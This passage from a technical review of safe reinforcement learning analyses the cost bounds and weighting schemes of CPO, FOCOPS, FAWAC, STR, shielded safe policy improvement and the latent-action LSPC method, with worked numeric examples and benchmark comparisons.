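With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, the bound lets the cost exceed the limit by 140. But if no step costs more than 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments. With the same $\delta$ and $\epsilon_c$, the bound then lets the cost exceed the limit by about 563, while the highest possible cost is 200.

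They also derived a stricter update that adds the possible error to the predicted cost. If the first policy was within the limit, this update would keep every later policy within it too, but they expected its steps to be too small for practical use. CPO uses the trust region instead of this penalty, which gives a weaker guarantee. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) criticise trust-region methods because the accuracy of the bound depends heavily on the size of the region, and because the methods don't formally guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

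CPO does much better in practice than its bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a narrow safe area, or to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot the limit during training. Fixed penalties did even worse on one task with a four-legged robot, where a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs and a weight of 5 stopped the robot from earning any reward.

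### Why fresh data matter

CPO measures the cost again before every update, which explains these results better than a bound that permits any cost. In the experiments, it ran the current policy for 50,000 or 100,000 steps each time, which gave it a direct estimate of $J_c(\pi_k)$ and a sample of the states the policy visits.

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and a bad update produces a policy with a cost of 12. The next batch of data shows this, and the cost condition then requires a predicted reduction of at least 2. If no policy in the trust region can achieve that reduction, CPO ignores reward for that update and only lowers the cost. But if the learner has no new data and wrongly estimates the cost as 8 when it is still 12, the same condition allows it to add another 2, which brings the true cost to 14.

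New data also allow the trust region to move. With $\delta = 0.01$, a single update can raise the probability of one of two equally likely actions from 50% to 57%. The next trust region is centred on the updated policy, so ten such updates, with a measurement after each one, can raise the probability above 99%.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), by Zhang, Vuong and Ross, introduced FOCOPS, which solves the same problem with less computation. CPO approximates the problem around the current network parameters and has to invert a very large matrix, at least approximately. FOCOPS first ignores the network and finds the best probabilities for the actions in each state. *CSPO* (2026) gives the solution as

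$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)}{Z(s)} \exp\left(\frac{A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \nu A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the weight on cost and $\lambda$ is the temperature. FOCOPS then fits the policy network to $\pi^*$, using actions sampled from $\pi_k$. It too has only an approximate bound on the worst violation, and it too needs to run the current policy.

### The offline bound

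An offline learner has samples from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ but none from $\pi_k$. In FAWAC, Koirala and colleagues therefore replace the trust region around $\pi_k$ with the condition $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \delta$, and derive a policy update with the same form as FOCOPS's. Because the centre of the region now stays fixed, the limit holds however many updates follow. At $\delta = 0.01$, if an action appears half the time in the log, the learned policy can take it at most 57% of the time.

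Their bound on the expected cost, averaged over the logged states, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[V_c^{\pi^*}(s)\right] \le \kappa + \frac{2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This allows twice the excess that CPO's bound does, because the prediction error depends on the distance between the new policy and the current one, while the trust region limits only how far each is from $\pi_\beta$. If the behaviour policy brakes and swerves equally often, the current policy may have moved to 57% braking and the new one to 57% swerving. Each is 7 percentage points from the behaviour policy, but they are 14 points from each other. The proof adds the two distances by the triangle inequality, which doubles the bound.

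The table gives the permitted excess for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, and the highest probability that an evenly chosen action can reach within the trust region.

| Trust region $\delta$ | 50% can rise to | Excess, CPO | Excess, FAWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 88% | 804 | 1,608 |
| 0.01 | 57% | 140 | 280 |
| 0.001 | 52.2% | 44 | 89 |
| 0.0001 | 50.7% | 14 | 28 |
| 0.0000068 | 50.2% | 3.7 | 7.3 |

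The divergence of 0.33 comes from the warehouse robot trained by advantage-weighted regression at a temperature of 1. With FAWAC's limit of 7.32, even guaranteeing no more than double the limit would require $\delta$ near 0.000007, which would make the policy practically a copy of the logged behavior.

These figures are somewhat too pessimistic because they hold $\epsilon_c$ fixed. When two policies are nearly identical, the change in expected cost at each step is also small. If every action's cost advantage is at most 1 in absolute value and the KL limit holds at every state, keeping the excess below 7.32 requires $\delta$ near 0.00009 instead. The probability of an action chosen half the time could then rise to only 50.7%.

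The bound also assumes that the current policy already meets the cost limit and that the cost advantages are correct, both of which are hard to check offline. FAWAC's estimates come from the log and can understate the deployed policy's cost. With CPO, such an error would show up in the next batch of data.

Another weakness of the proof is that Koirala and colleagues average the distance between policies over the states that the behaviour policy visits, whereas CPO's theorem averages it over the states that the current policy visits. This makes no difference if the KL limit holds at every state. But if it holds only on average over the log, the new policy could differ greatly from $\pi_\beta$ in a state that makes up 0.1% of the log but half of the current policy's visits.

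### Staying close to an unsafe policy

A policy that exactly matches an unsafe behaviour policy is also unsafe. A policy that imitates the whole log has zero divergence from the behaviour policy, but in tests by Liu and colleagues it far exceeded the cost limit.

Suppose the logged drivers chose a dangerous manoeuvre half the time. With a trust region of 0.0000068, the new policy must still choose it at least 49.8% of the time. If the region is wide enough for the policy to stop choosing it, the bound on cost is far above any possible cost. Koirala and colleagues avoid this conflict in their derivation by assuming that training starts from a policy that is both within the cost limit and close to $\pi_\beta$, but if the log is unsafe, there may be no such policy. The bound is too weak to explain FAWAC's low costs in tests, so they must come from the cost term in its policy update.

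Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) make the same distinction in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. They note that offline methods stay near the log to keep their value estimates reliable, and that this does not imply safety. Their own method does use closeness to the behaviour policy as a safety constraint, but only because they assume that this policy stays within a known safe set. They build such a policy either from a hand-designed controller or by imitating a dataset with no unsafe states, though they acknowledge that the imitating policy can still choose actions that lead out of the safe set.

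### Limiting which actions are possible instead of how likely they are

A KL limit restricts the probability, or *density*, of each action. A *support* constraint, which Kumar and colleagues prefer, is looser because it lets the policy assign any probability to any action that the behaviour policy sometimes took.

*Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined this constraint with small policy updates. Its method, STR, starts from an estimate of the behaviour policy and multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its advantage. As in advantage-weighted regression, an unlogged action keeps a probability of zero, but the next update starts from the new policy instead of returning to $\pi_\beta$.

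Suppose the logged actions are 90% braking and 10% detours, with reward values of 5 and 7. At a temperature of 2, each update multiplies the odds of the detour by $e$. The detour reaches 23% after one update and 94% after five. Ordinary advantage-weighted regression, which always starts from the log, would stay at 23%.

STR samples actions from the log, not from its current policy, and corrects for the difference by giving each logged action the additional weight $\pi_k(a \mid s)/\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$. If the current policy has drifted toward an action that isn't in the log, that action receives no weight, and the next update moves the policy back toward logged actions.

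Mao and colleagues prove two results about reward. If the action values are exact, every update improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only logged actions. If the values contain errors, an update can lower the return, but only by a bounded amount. They call the second result "safe policy improvement", meaning that an update can't make the return collapse. Their problem has no cost function for safety violations, so both theorems could hold even if the policy caused more collisions after every update.

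They also try to show that a density constraint is too restrictive. They prove that a policy within divergence $\delta$ of the log can improve on its return by at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\delta}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is below $V_{\max}$ only if $\delta$ is less than 0.0002, so the result is about as uninformative as the bounds on cost. Their experiments are better evidence. On 15 locomotion tasks from D4RL, a benchmark that scores only reward, STR had a combined score of 1,162, compared with 976 for AWAC, a similar method that returns to the behaviour policy at each update. On six maze tasks the scores were 430 and 132.

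The extra freedom that a support constraint allows can be unsafe. Suppose 1% of the logged drivers ran a red light, which saves time. A density limit of 0.33 prevents the new policy from running red lights more than about 17% of the time, while a support constraint would allow it to run every one. The support constraint protects against errors in the values of unlogged actions, but it needs a separate cost constraint to protect against logged actions that are known to be dangerous.

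A later method, from *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025), goes slightly beyond the log by allowing any action within a certain distance of a logged one when it estimates values. This approximates the support constraint without a model of the behaviour policy. The distance is larger around actions with a low reward advantage, where there is more to gain from searching. The theory again covers only reward, and the rule could work badly in tasks with hazards. Full braking often has a low reward advantage, so the method would search widely around it, even though braking somewhat less hard can turn a safe stop into a crash.

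### Trust regions for the worst episodes

A trust region can also limit the tail of the cost distribution instead of its average. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 100 in 4% of its episodes and no cost in the others. Its average cost is 4, the same as that of a robot that incurs a cost of 4 every time, but its CVaR at 5% is 80 instead of 4.

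In *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, Kim and Oh (2022) developed a trust-region method that limits CVaR and can reuse data from earlier policies. Their error bound multiplies the new policy's distance from the policy that collected the data by its distance from the current policy. This product is zero when the policy doesn't change, even if the data are old. FAWAC's bound stays the same in that case.

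They also shrink the trust region as the current policy moves away from the stored data. With $\delta = 0.01$, a policy at a divergence of 0.1 from the data may change by only about 0.0008 at the next update. Their learner collects new data in every round, which gradually brings the stored data closer to the current policy. With a fixed log, the data would stay the same and the policy would almost stop changing.

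Kim and Oh assume that episode costs follow a normal distribution, which lets them calculate CVaR from the mean and variance. This is a poor assumption for rare accidents. The robot with a true CVaR of 80 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 19.6, so the normal formula gives a CVaR of only 44.

### Safe policy improvement with a shield

*Safe policy improvement* is another way to obtain a guarantee from a fixed log. It uses statistics to look for a policy that, with high probability, performs at least as well as an existing one, apart from a small permitted loss. A common method changes the existing policy only where the log contains enough examples of an action. This approach assumes the existing policy is already safe.

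In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) remove that assumption by adding a *shield*, which blocks actions that are too likely to end in an unsafe state. They build the shield from the log in three steps.

1. For each state and action, estimate the probability of every possible next state, and put an interval around each estimate. If the log contains the action $N$ times, the interval extends by $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_T)/(2N)}$ in each direction, where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance of error for one transition.
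2. Calculate the probability of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one. Use the worst transition probabilities within the intervals, and assume that the controller takes the safest available actions afterwards.
3. Block the action unless this worst-case probability is above $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the accepted risk.

The learner then improves the policy using only the remaining actions. Where data are scarce, it falls back on the existing policy with the blocked actions removed.

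The guarantee requires more prior knowledge than other offline methods in this field do. The designer must know which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. Every state must also have at least one action that passes the test. If a state has no such action, the learner uses the actions closest to passing, and the guarantee no longer applies.

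Galesloot and colleagues set the total chance of error to 10%, so with probability at least 90%, the intervals computed from the log contain all the true transition probabilities. In that case, every action that passes the shield has a true risk of at most $\theta$, provided that the safest actions follow it. The experiments use a $\theta$ of 0.01 in the largest benchmark and 0.2 in the other three.

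The condition about later actions matters because the learned policy doesn't have to take the safest ones. Suppose a robot can repeatedly choose an action with a 10% chance of failure, and could switch to a perfectly safe route at any time. A 20% risk threshold allows the action every time, because the safe route would add no further risk. But a policy that takes the action ten times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Galesloot and colleagues say that they ignore past risk to keep the calculation tractable. Their theorem limits the risk of each choice, assuming a safe continuation, but not the risk of the policy as a whole.

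Narrow intervals also require a lot of data. The Frozen Lake benchmark is an eight-by-eight grid where a slippery surface can push the agent sideways. With 64 states, four actions and up to three outcomes for each, it has at most 768 transitions. With that many transitions, 100 examples of an action leave a margin of 22 percentage points on each side, and a margin of 2 points requires more than 10,000 examples. With only three examples, the interval covers every possible probability, so the shield has to be based on the worst outcome that the transition graph allows. Many states may then have no action that passes, so the guarantee is least likely to apply when data are scarce.

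The experiments nevertheless show the largest benefit with small datasets. Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times and compared two improvement methods with and without a shield. On a simplified Pacman game, the worst 1% of the shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, where a negative return means a policy has a chance of falling into a hole, the shielded policies almost never had one. On randomly generated problems, the shielded methods' returns started slightly below zero, so some risk remained. More data could make the shielded version of the existing policy worse, because narrower intervals let riskier actions pass the fixed threshold.

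These problems are much smaller than the robot tasks. Three of the benchmarks have between 26 and 64 states, Pacman has about 118,000, and each has four or five actions. The four-legged robot in the CPO experiments has 32 continuous state variables. Dividing each variable into just two ranges would give more than 4 billion states. A shield for such a robot would have to group many states together, and its intervals would be valid only if the states in each group had nearly the same transition probabilities.

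## How can a cost budget be built into the weights on logged actions?

FAWAC builds on advantage-weighted regression, which imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those that earned more reward. FAWAC also reduces an action's weight if it raises expected future cost. Koirala and colleagues derive the form of this reduction from a policy update with a cost limit.

### From a constrained update to a weight

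Take one logged state $s$, and let $A_r$ and $A_c$ be the reward and cost advantages of its actions under the current policy. The update chooses new action probabilities by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A_r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A_c(s,a) \le b(s), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \delta$$

Here $b(s)$ is the remaining budget, which is proportional to $\kappa - V_c(s)$. If the cost limit $\kappa$ is 7.32 and the current policy's expected future cost $V_c(s)$ is 5, the new policy may choose somewhat higher-cost actions. If $V_c(s)$ is 9, the remaining budget is negative and the new policy has to choose lower-cost actions.

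The method of Lagrange multipliers puts a price $\nu$ on cost and a price $\lambda$ on divergence from the log. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[A_r(s,a) - \nu A_c(s,a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}\right] + \nu\, b(s) + \lambda\delta$$

Setting its derivative with respect to each probability to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

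$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \nu A_c(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is the FOCOPS solution with the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ in place of the current policy. As in ordinary advantage-weighted regression, FAWAC then trains its policy network to imitate the logged actions, but weights each one by $\exp((A_r - \nu A_c)/\lambda)$.

The multiplier $\nu$ is an exchange rate, since one unit of extra future cost cancels $\nu$ units of extra reward. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the policy reacts to the difference. Koirala and colleagues use $\lambda = 2$ and a penalty of $\nu = 20$. Suppose a state has three equally common logged actions, each with a reward advantage of 2:

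| Cost advantage | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty | Share of new policy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 70.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.14 | 3.5% |

If each violation costs 1, a cost advantage of 0.1 equals a 10% chance of one more violation now. The third action would need a reward advantage of 8 instead of 2 to get the same weight as the first. An action that is certain to cause an extra violation has a weight of about 0.0001, so the penalty almost excludes it. But if two actions differ by 0.01 in future cost, the penalty changes their relative weights by only about 10%.

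### Two assumptions about feasibility

The derivation assumes that every logged state is feasible, meaning that some policy can keep the expected future cost from that state at or below $\kappa$. In an infeasible state, there may be no choice of actions that meets the cost condition, and the update then has no solution. The multiplier grows without limit, and the formula puts more and more probability on the logged action with the lowest cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that multipliers tending to infinity in very dangerous states cause numerical problems.

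FAWAC avoids this by capping $\nu$ at 20. In an infeasible state, its weights therefore still strongly favor low-cost actions, but reward keeps some influence, unlike in FISOR. An action that adds 0.3 more to the future cost than another still gets the larger weight if its reward advantage is more than 6 higher.

The second assumption is that the starting policy already meets the cost limit. A policy's average advantage measured against itself is zero, so a starting policy within the limit satisfies the cost condition unchanged, and the update has at least one solution. If the starting policy exceeds the limit, there may be no safe policy close enough to the log.

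*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* makes the same assumption for FOCOPS. FOCOPS can check it by running the policy, but FAWAC can't. On the six benchmark tasks that Koirala and colleagues used, a policy that imitates the whole log has an average normalised cost of 3.17, and Liu and colleagues found that it exceeds the limit on five of them. A policy that starts close to the log is therefore likely to be unsafe. Even if it were safe, the assumption would be sure to hold only for the first update, because the trust-region bound is so loose.

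### A learned multiplier or a fixed penalty

Koirala and colleagues tested two ways to set $\nu$. (A third variant, FAWAC-T, is for logs dominated by unsafe runs with high rewards.)

FAWAC-M learns a multiplier for each state. It raises $\nu(s)$ where the estimated cost value is above $\kappa$ and lowers it where the value is below, within the range from 0 to 20:

$$\nu(s) \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,\,20]}\big(\nu(s) + \alpha\,(V_c(s) - \kappa)\big)$$

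where $\alpha$ is the step size. This rule comes from FOCOPS and leaves out a term, the average cost advantage of the new policy. FOCOPS treats that term as zero because the new policy is close to the current one. The approximation is weaker in FAWAC, whose $V_c$ is a lower expectile. For the warehouse robot at $\tau = 0.9$, a policy that always takes the detour has an average cost advantage of 0.36, which the multiplier ignores.

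FAWAC-P uses no learned multiplier:

$$\nu(s) = \begin{cases} 20 & \text{if } V_c(s) > \kappa \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The idea comes from exact penalty methods. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that penalizing a policy for the amount by which it exceeds its cost limit gives the same solutions as enforcing the limit, provided the penalty is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. That multiplier is the extra reward the best policy could earn per unit of extra cost allowed. If a robot could earn 30 more reward for each extra violation, a penalty of 20 per violation would be too small to stop it. Doubling every reward would also double the required penalty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the largest multiplier is intractable to estimate, and they used a fixed penalty of 5 in all their experiments.

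FAWAC-P's penalty switches on abruptly. An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.3 has a weight of 2.72 when $V_c(s) = 7.3$ and 0.14 when $V_c(s) = 7.4$. Below the limit, cost doesn't affect the weights, even for an action that takes the expected cost well above $\kappa$. Applying the penalty only after the limit is passed may be acceptable when costs build up slowly and the policy can still reduce them, but it is a poor rule when it is too late to act, as with a car that can no longer stop.

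The switch also conflicts with the first assumption. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V_c(s)$ approaches the lowest cost that logged actions can achieve. It would then exceed $\kappa$ only in states where no combination of logged actions can meet the limit. If the log contained no such states, the penalty would never apply, and FAWAC-P would be ordinary advantage-weighted regression, which does not account for cost. In practice, $V_c$ is higher than this minimum because $\tau$ is below 1, so the penalty can also apply in feasible states.

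*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later method that Koirala also worked on, reverses this choice by fitting $V_c$ to an upper expectile so that it doesn't underestimate cost. With $\tau = 0.7$, the warehouse robot's cost value would be 0.48 instead of 0.32. The higher $V_c$ raises the cost estimates for earlier actions, and in FAWAC-P it would switch the penalty on sooner. It doesn't by itself change the relative weights of actions in the same state, because the same $V_c$ is subtracted from each.

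At each training step, LexiSafe first updates the policy to reduce cost, without using reward. It then updates the same network with a weight like FAWAC's, using a multiplier that it adjusts during training.

### Results on the full data

Koirala and colleagues tested both variants on six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, in which a ball, a car or a drone runs along a track or moves in a circle. They used cost limits of 10, 20 and 40, three training seeds and 20 evaluation episodes per seed. The table gives averages over the six tasks. It also includes a policy that imitates only the safe episodes. Koirala and colleagues left this policy out of their comparison, but Liu and colleagues tested it on the same tasks.

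| Method | Normalised return | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| FAWAC-P | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| FAWAC-M | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| FISOR | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Imitation of safe episodes | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Imitation of the whole log | 0.64 | 3.17 |

FAWAC-P has only a slightly lower return than imitation of the whole log, but its cost is about 95% lower. It also has a higher return and a much lower cost than imitation of the safe episodes, so the weights do more than filter out unsafe episodes. FAWAC-M has about the same return as imitation of the safe episodes, but a lower cost.

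The Constrained Decision Transformer has the highest return of the methods whose average cost is within the limit, but it exceeded the limit on BallRun and BallCircle. Because it takes the cost limit as an input, it can use more of the budget when the limit is loose. Koirala and colleagues used $\kappa = 7.32$ throughout, so FAWAC's training did not depend on which of the three limits applied. A normalised cost of 0.17 therefore corresponds to a total of about 2.9 per episode, which is 29% of the strictest limit and 7% of the loosest. A larger $\kappa$ might have led to more reward under the limit of 40. The experiment shows that FAWAC-P can stay well below these limits, but not that it can use a larger budget well.

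The fixed penalty in FAWAC-P did better than the learned one in FAWAC-M. In a state above the limit, FAWAC-M applies a smaller penalty than FAWAC-P until its multiplier reaches 20, and never a larger one, which could explain its higher cost. Its lower return suggests that it also penalised cost in states that already met the limit, perhaps because the multiplier was slow to fall. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) reports that networks which learn a multiplier for each state tend to oscillate and become unstable, so it uses a fixed penalty instead.

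### How much depends on the temperature and the penalty?

The table shows the different effects of the two settings on the weight of an action with a reward advantage of 2 in a state where the penalty applies.

| Temperature $\lambda$ | Penalty $\nu$ | $A_c = 0$ | $A_c = 0.1$ | $A_c = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.72 | 2.12 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 20 | 7.39 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
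| 5 | 20 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

A smaller penalty gives cost less weight relative to reward. A higher temperature gives both less weight, which keeps the policy closer to the logged behavior and is dangerous when that behavior is unsafe. A low temperature magnifies errors in the estimated advantages because the weights are exponential. With a penalty of 20, an error in the cost advantage matters 20 times as much as an equal error in the reward advantage.

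Experiments with other methods show that a fixed penalty can be hard to choose. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares five fixed multipliers on DroneCircle under three cost limits. Under the loosest limit, the normalised costs were 2.27, 2.21, 1.88, 0.08 and 0.00. The first three multipliers broke the limit, and the last two left almost all of the budget unused. A method that adapted the multiplier during training had a cost of 0.85. Under the strictest limit, the fixed multipliers gave costs between 0.00 and 18.18, and the adaptive method had a cost of 0.23.

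Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in a MetaDrive task with separate costs for crashes and speeding. They subtracted a weighted sum of the two costs from the reward and trained a policy on the result with implicit Q-learning. They kept the weight on speeding at 1 and tried crash weights from 10 to 5,000. None gave a satisfactory policy, and larger weights did not reliably reduce violations.

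These penalties applied in every state, whereas FAWAC-P's applies only above the limit, so FAWAC-P should be less likely to give up reward unnecessarily. The penalty is still hard to choose, because doing so normally requires running several candidate policies and measuring their costs. An offline learner can't do that before deployment.

### What a discounted budget of 7.32 permits

Koirala and colleagues don't state their discount factor, but $7.32 = 20 \times 0.99^{100}$, which implies $\gamma = 0.99$. The calculation follows a rule from Zhang and colleagues, who prove that if the expected discounted cost is at most $\epsilon\gamma^T$ in every state, then none of the next $T$ steps has an expected cost above $\epsilon$.

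In this rule, $\epsilon$ limits the cost of a single step, but Koirala and colleagues set it to 20, their limit for the whole episode. If no step can cost more than 1, a guarantee that no step costs more than 20 is trivial. However, a similar argument limits the total over 100 steps. Discounting multiplies each step's cost by at least $0.99^{99}$, so a discounted total of at most 7.32 means an undiscounted total of at most $7.32/0.99^{99}$, or about 19.8.

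Longer episodes can cost much more. Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 0.0732 at every step. Its expected discounted cost is

$$\frac{0.0732}{1 - 0.99} = 7.32$$

from every state, so it always meets the limit. Over 1,000 steps, its expected total is 73.

The worst case is slightly higher. The expected cost at step $t$ is $V_t - \gamma V_{t+1}$, where $V_t$ is the expected discounted cost from that step onward. Adding this up over $N$ steps, with every $V_t$ between 0 and $\kappa$, gives

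$$\text{expected total cost} \le \kappa\,\big[1 + (1-\gamma)(N-1)\big]$$

For $\kappa = 7.32$, this is 14.6 over 100 steps, 29 over 300 steps and 80 over 1,000 steps. The constraint therefore guarantees an average episode cost of at most 10 for episodes of up to 37 steps, at most 20 for up to 174, and at most 40 for up to 447. FAWAC-P's measured cost of about 2.9 is well below its budget for a 300-step episode, so the budget alone doesn't explain the good result.

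A designer can also use the formula to choose $\kappa$ for a given cost budget. To keep the average cost of an episode at or below 10, $\kappa$ should be about 2.5 for 300 steps and about 0.9 for 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues, who wanted policies with no violations, set $\kappa$ to 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that keeps the expected total cost over 1,000 steps to at most 1.1.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes cumulative cost limits in general because they lack rigorous guarantees of persistent safety and because choosing the threshold requires tuning or prior knowledge of the environment. The formula helps with choosing the threshold when the episode length and an acceptable total cost are known, but it does not help guarantee persistent safety.

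A fixed $\kappa$ also takes no account of what has already happened. If bad luck has caused a robot seven violations, its next state still has a limit of 7.32, the same as for a robot that has had none. Brahmanage and Kumar instead make the remaining budget part of the state. In a system where each action has only one outcome, a budget of $d$ changes after a cost of $c$ to

$$d' = \frac{d - c}{\gamma}$$

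The division by $\gamma$ accounts for the lower weight of later costs. A robot that starts with a budget of 7.32 has 0.57 left after seven violations in a row. If it goes 100 steps without a violation, its budget grows to 20. But a robot with a steady cost of 0.0732 per step keeps a budget of exactly 7.32, so this method doesn't solve the problem that discounting causes in long episodes.

The exact remaining budget is unreliable when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot has a budget of 1, and its next action is equally likely to lead to a state where the safest policy has a cost of 0 or one where it has a cost of 2. Ignoring the discount, the expected cost is 1, which fits the budget. But half the time, the robot will reach a state where every action exceeds the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity in random environments.

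## Can safety be imposed through a latent representation of actions?

FAWAC's weights make a policy imitate low-cost actions more strongly, but they don't limit what the finished policy can output. A *latent-variable* policy has such a limit built in. It produces a short list of numbers, the latent code, which a separate network converts into an action. If every code in some range decoded to a safe action, a policy confined to that range would be safe however strongly it was trained to maximize reward. Koirala and colleagues apply this idea in LSPC (Latent Safety-Prioritized Constraints), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. FOCAL, by Keswani and colleagues, uses the same kind of network but relies on hazard values for safety.

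### The conditional variational autoencoder

Both methods use a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE), which learns to compress logged actions into codes and to recover them. Its *encoder* $q(z \mid s,a)$ maps a logged state and action to a normal distribution over codes $z$. Its *decoder* $D(s,z)$ maps the state and a code to an action. The *prior* over codes is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number in the code. After training, the policy has no logged action to encode, so it draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

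For a decoder with a fixed amount of noise, training minimises a loss of this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\|a - D(s,z)\|^2\right] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid s,a) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the error in recovering the logged action. The second keeps the codes close to the prior. Without it, the encoder could put codes anywhere, and a code drawn from the prior would usually be one the decoder was not trained on. For a one-dimensional code with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\rho$, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + \rho^2 - 1 - \ln \rho^2)$. It is zero when $m = 0$ and $\rho = 1$, but then the code contains no information about the action. A more informative code with $m = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$ has a divergence of 0.82. The constant $\beta$, which is 0.5 in both LSPC and FOCAL, sets the balance between the two terms.

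A CVAE can represent several actions for the same state. For example, if the logged robot sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, negative latent codes can decode to steering left and positive codes to steering right.

Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, trained a policy that outputs a code made up of numbers between −2 and 2. A fixed decoder turns the code into an action, so the policy can only choose among actions the decoder generates. This works much like a support constraint. If 10% of the logged actions are detours and the decoder maps codes above 1.28 to detours, the policy can take a detour every time by outputting 1.5. But PLAS has no cost function, so limiting the range of codes only keeps actions close to those in the log.

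### How LSPC makes low-cost actions more likely

LSPC trains the CVAE to prefer low-cost actions. It multiplies both terms of the loss by

$$w_c(s,a) = \exp\big(\lambda\,(V_c(s) - Q_c(s,a))\big)$$

with an inverse temperature of $\lambda = 2$ and a cap of 200. The warehouse robot brakes half the time, at an expected cost of 0.2, and takes a detour the other half, at 0.6. The weights are 1.27 for braking and 0.57 for the detour, so a CVAE that fits them exactly generates braking 69% of the time.

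These weights are milder than FAWAC's penalty. An action that causes one more violation than another gets about 14% of the other's weight, compared with 0.005% under FAWAC. On the MetaDrive tasks, Koirala and colleagues also set the weight to zero for transitions with an estimated cost value above 0.02.

They derive two policies from the trained decoder. The conservative one, LSPC-S, draws random codes but keeps each of the 32 numbers in a code between −0.25 and 0.25. The other, LSPC-O, trains a second encoder $\mu(z \mid s)$ to pursue reward. This encoder sees only the state and learns to choose codes that decode to rewarding logged actions. Its loss is the usual advantage-weighted regression, with the decoder frozen:

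$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\; z \sim \mu}\left[\exp\big(\zeta A_r(s,a)\big)\, \log p(a \mid s,z)\right]$$

Here $\zeta = 2$ is the inverse temperature for reward, and $p(a \mid s,z)$ is the decoder's probability of the logged action. A squashing function keeps each number in the code between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.25 on most tasks, but 0.6 on all the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks except AntRun. Koirala and colleagues raised it on those tasks to earn more reward, because LSPC's costs were low enough to allow it. Someone training a policy offline couldn't know that before deploying it. On a MetaDrive task, raising the limit increased both LSPC-O's return and its cost. Koirala and colleagues describe the choice of $\epsilon$ as a key limitation, since no theory yet relates it to cost.

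### Why a likely code can decode to an unsafe action

The argument for LSPC-S is that codes near the centre of the prior are likely, and likely codes should decode to likely actions, which the weighting has made safer. Zhou and colleagues claim the link between likely codes and likely actions only "in expectation", which is an average over all codes and tells us little about any particular one. The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) says that the link holds "ideally".

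Cost weighting may encourage the decoder to put safe actions near the centre of the latent space, but it doesn't guarantee this. Suppose half of the logged actions in a state each cause one more violation than the others. The cost weights reduce these unsafe actions to 12% of what the decoder generates. The decoder could assign this 12% to codes between −0.15 and 0.15 and the safe actions to all other codes. It would then generate both kinds of action in the right proportions, but a policy that always used the central code would always take an unsafe action.

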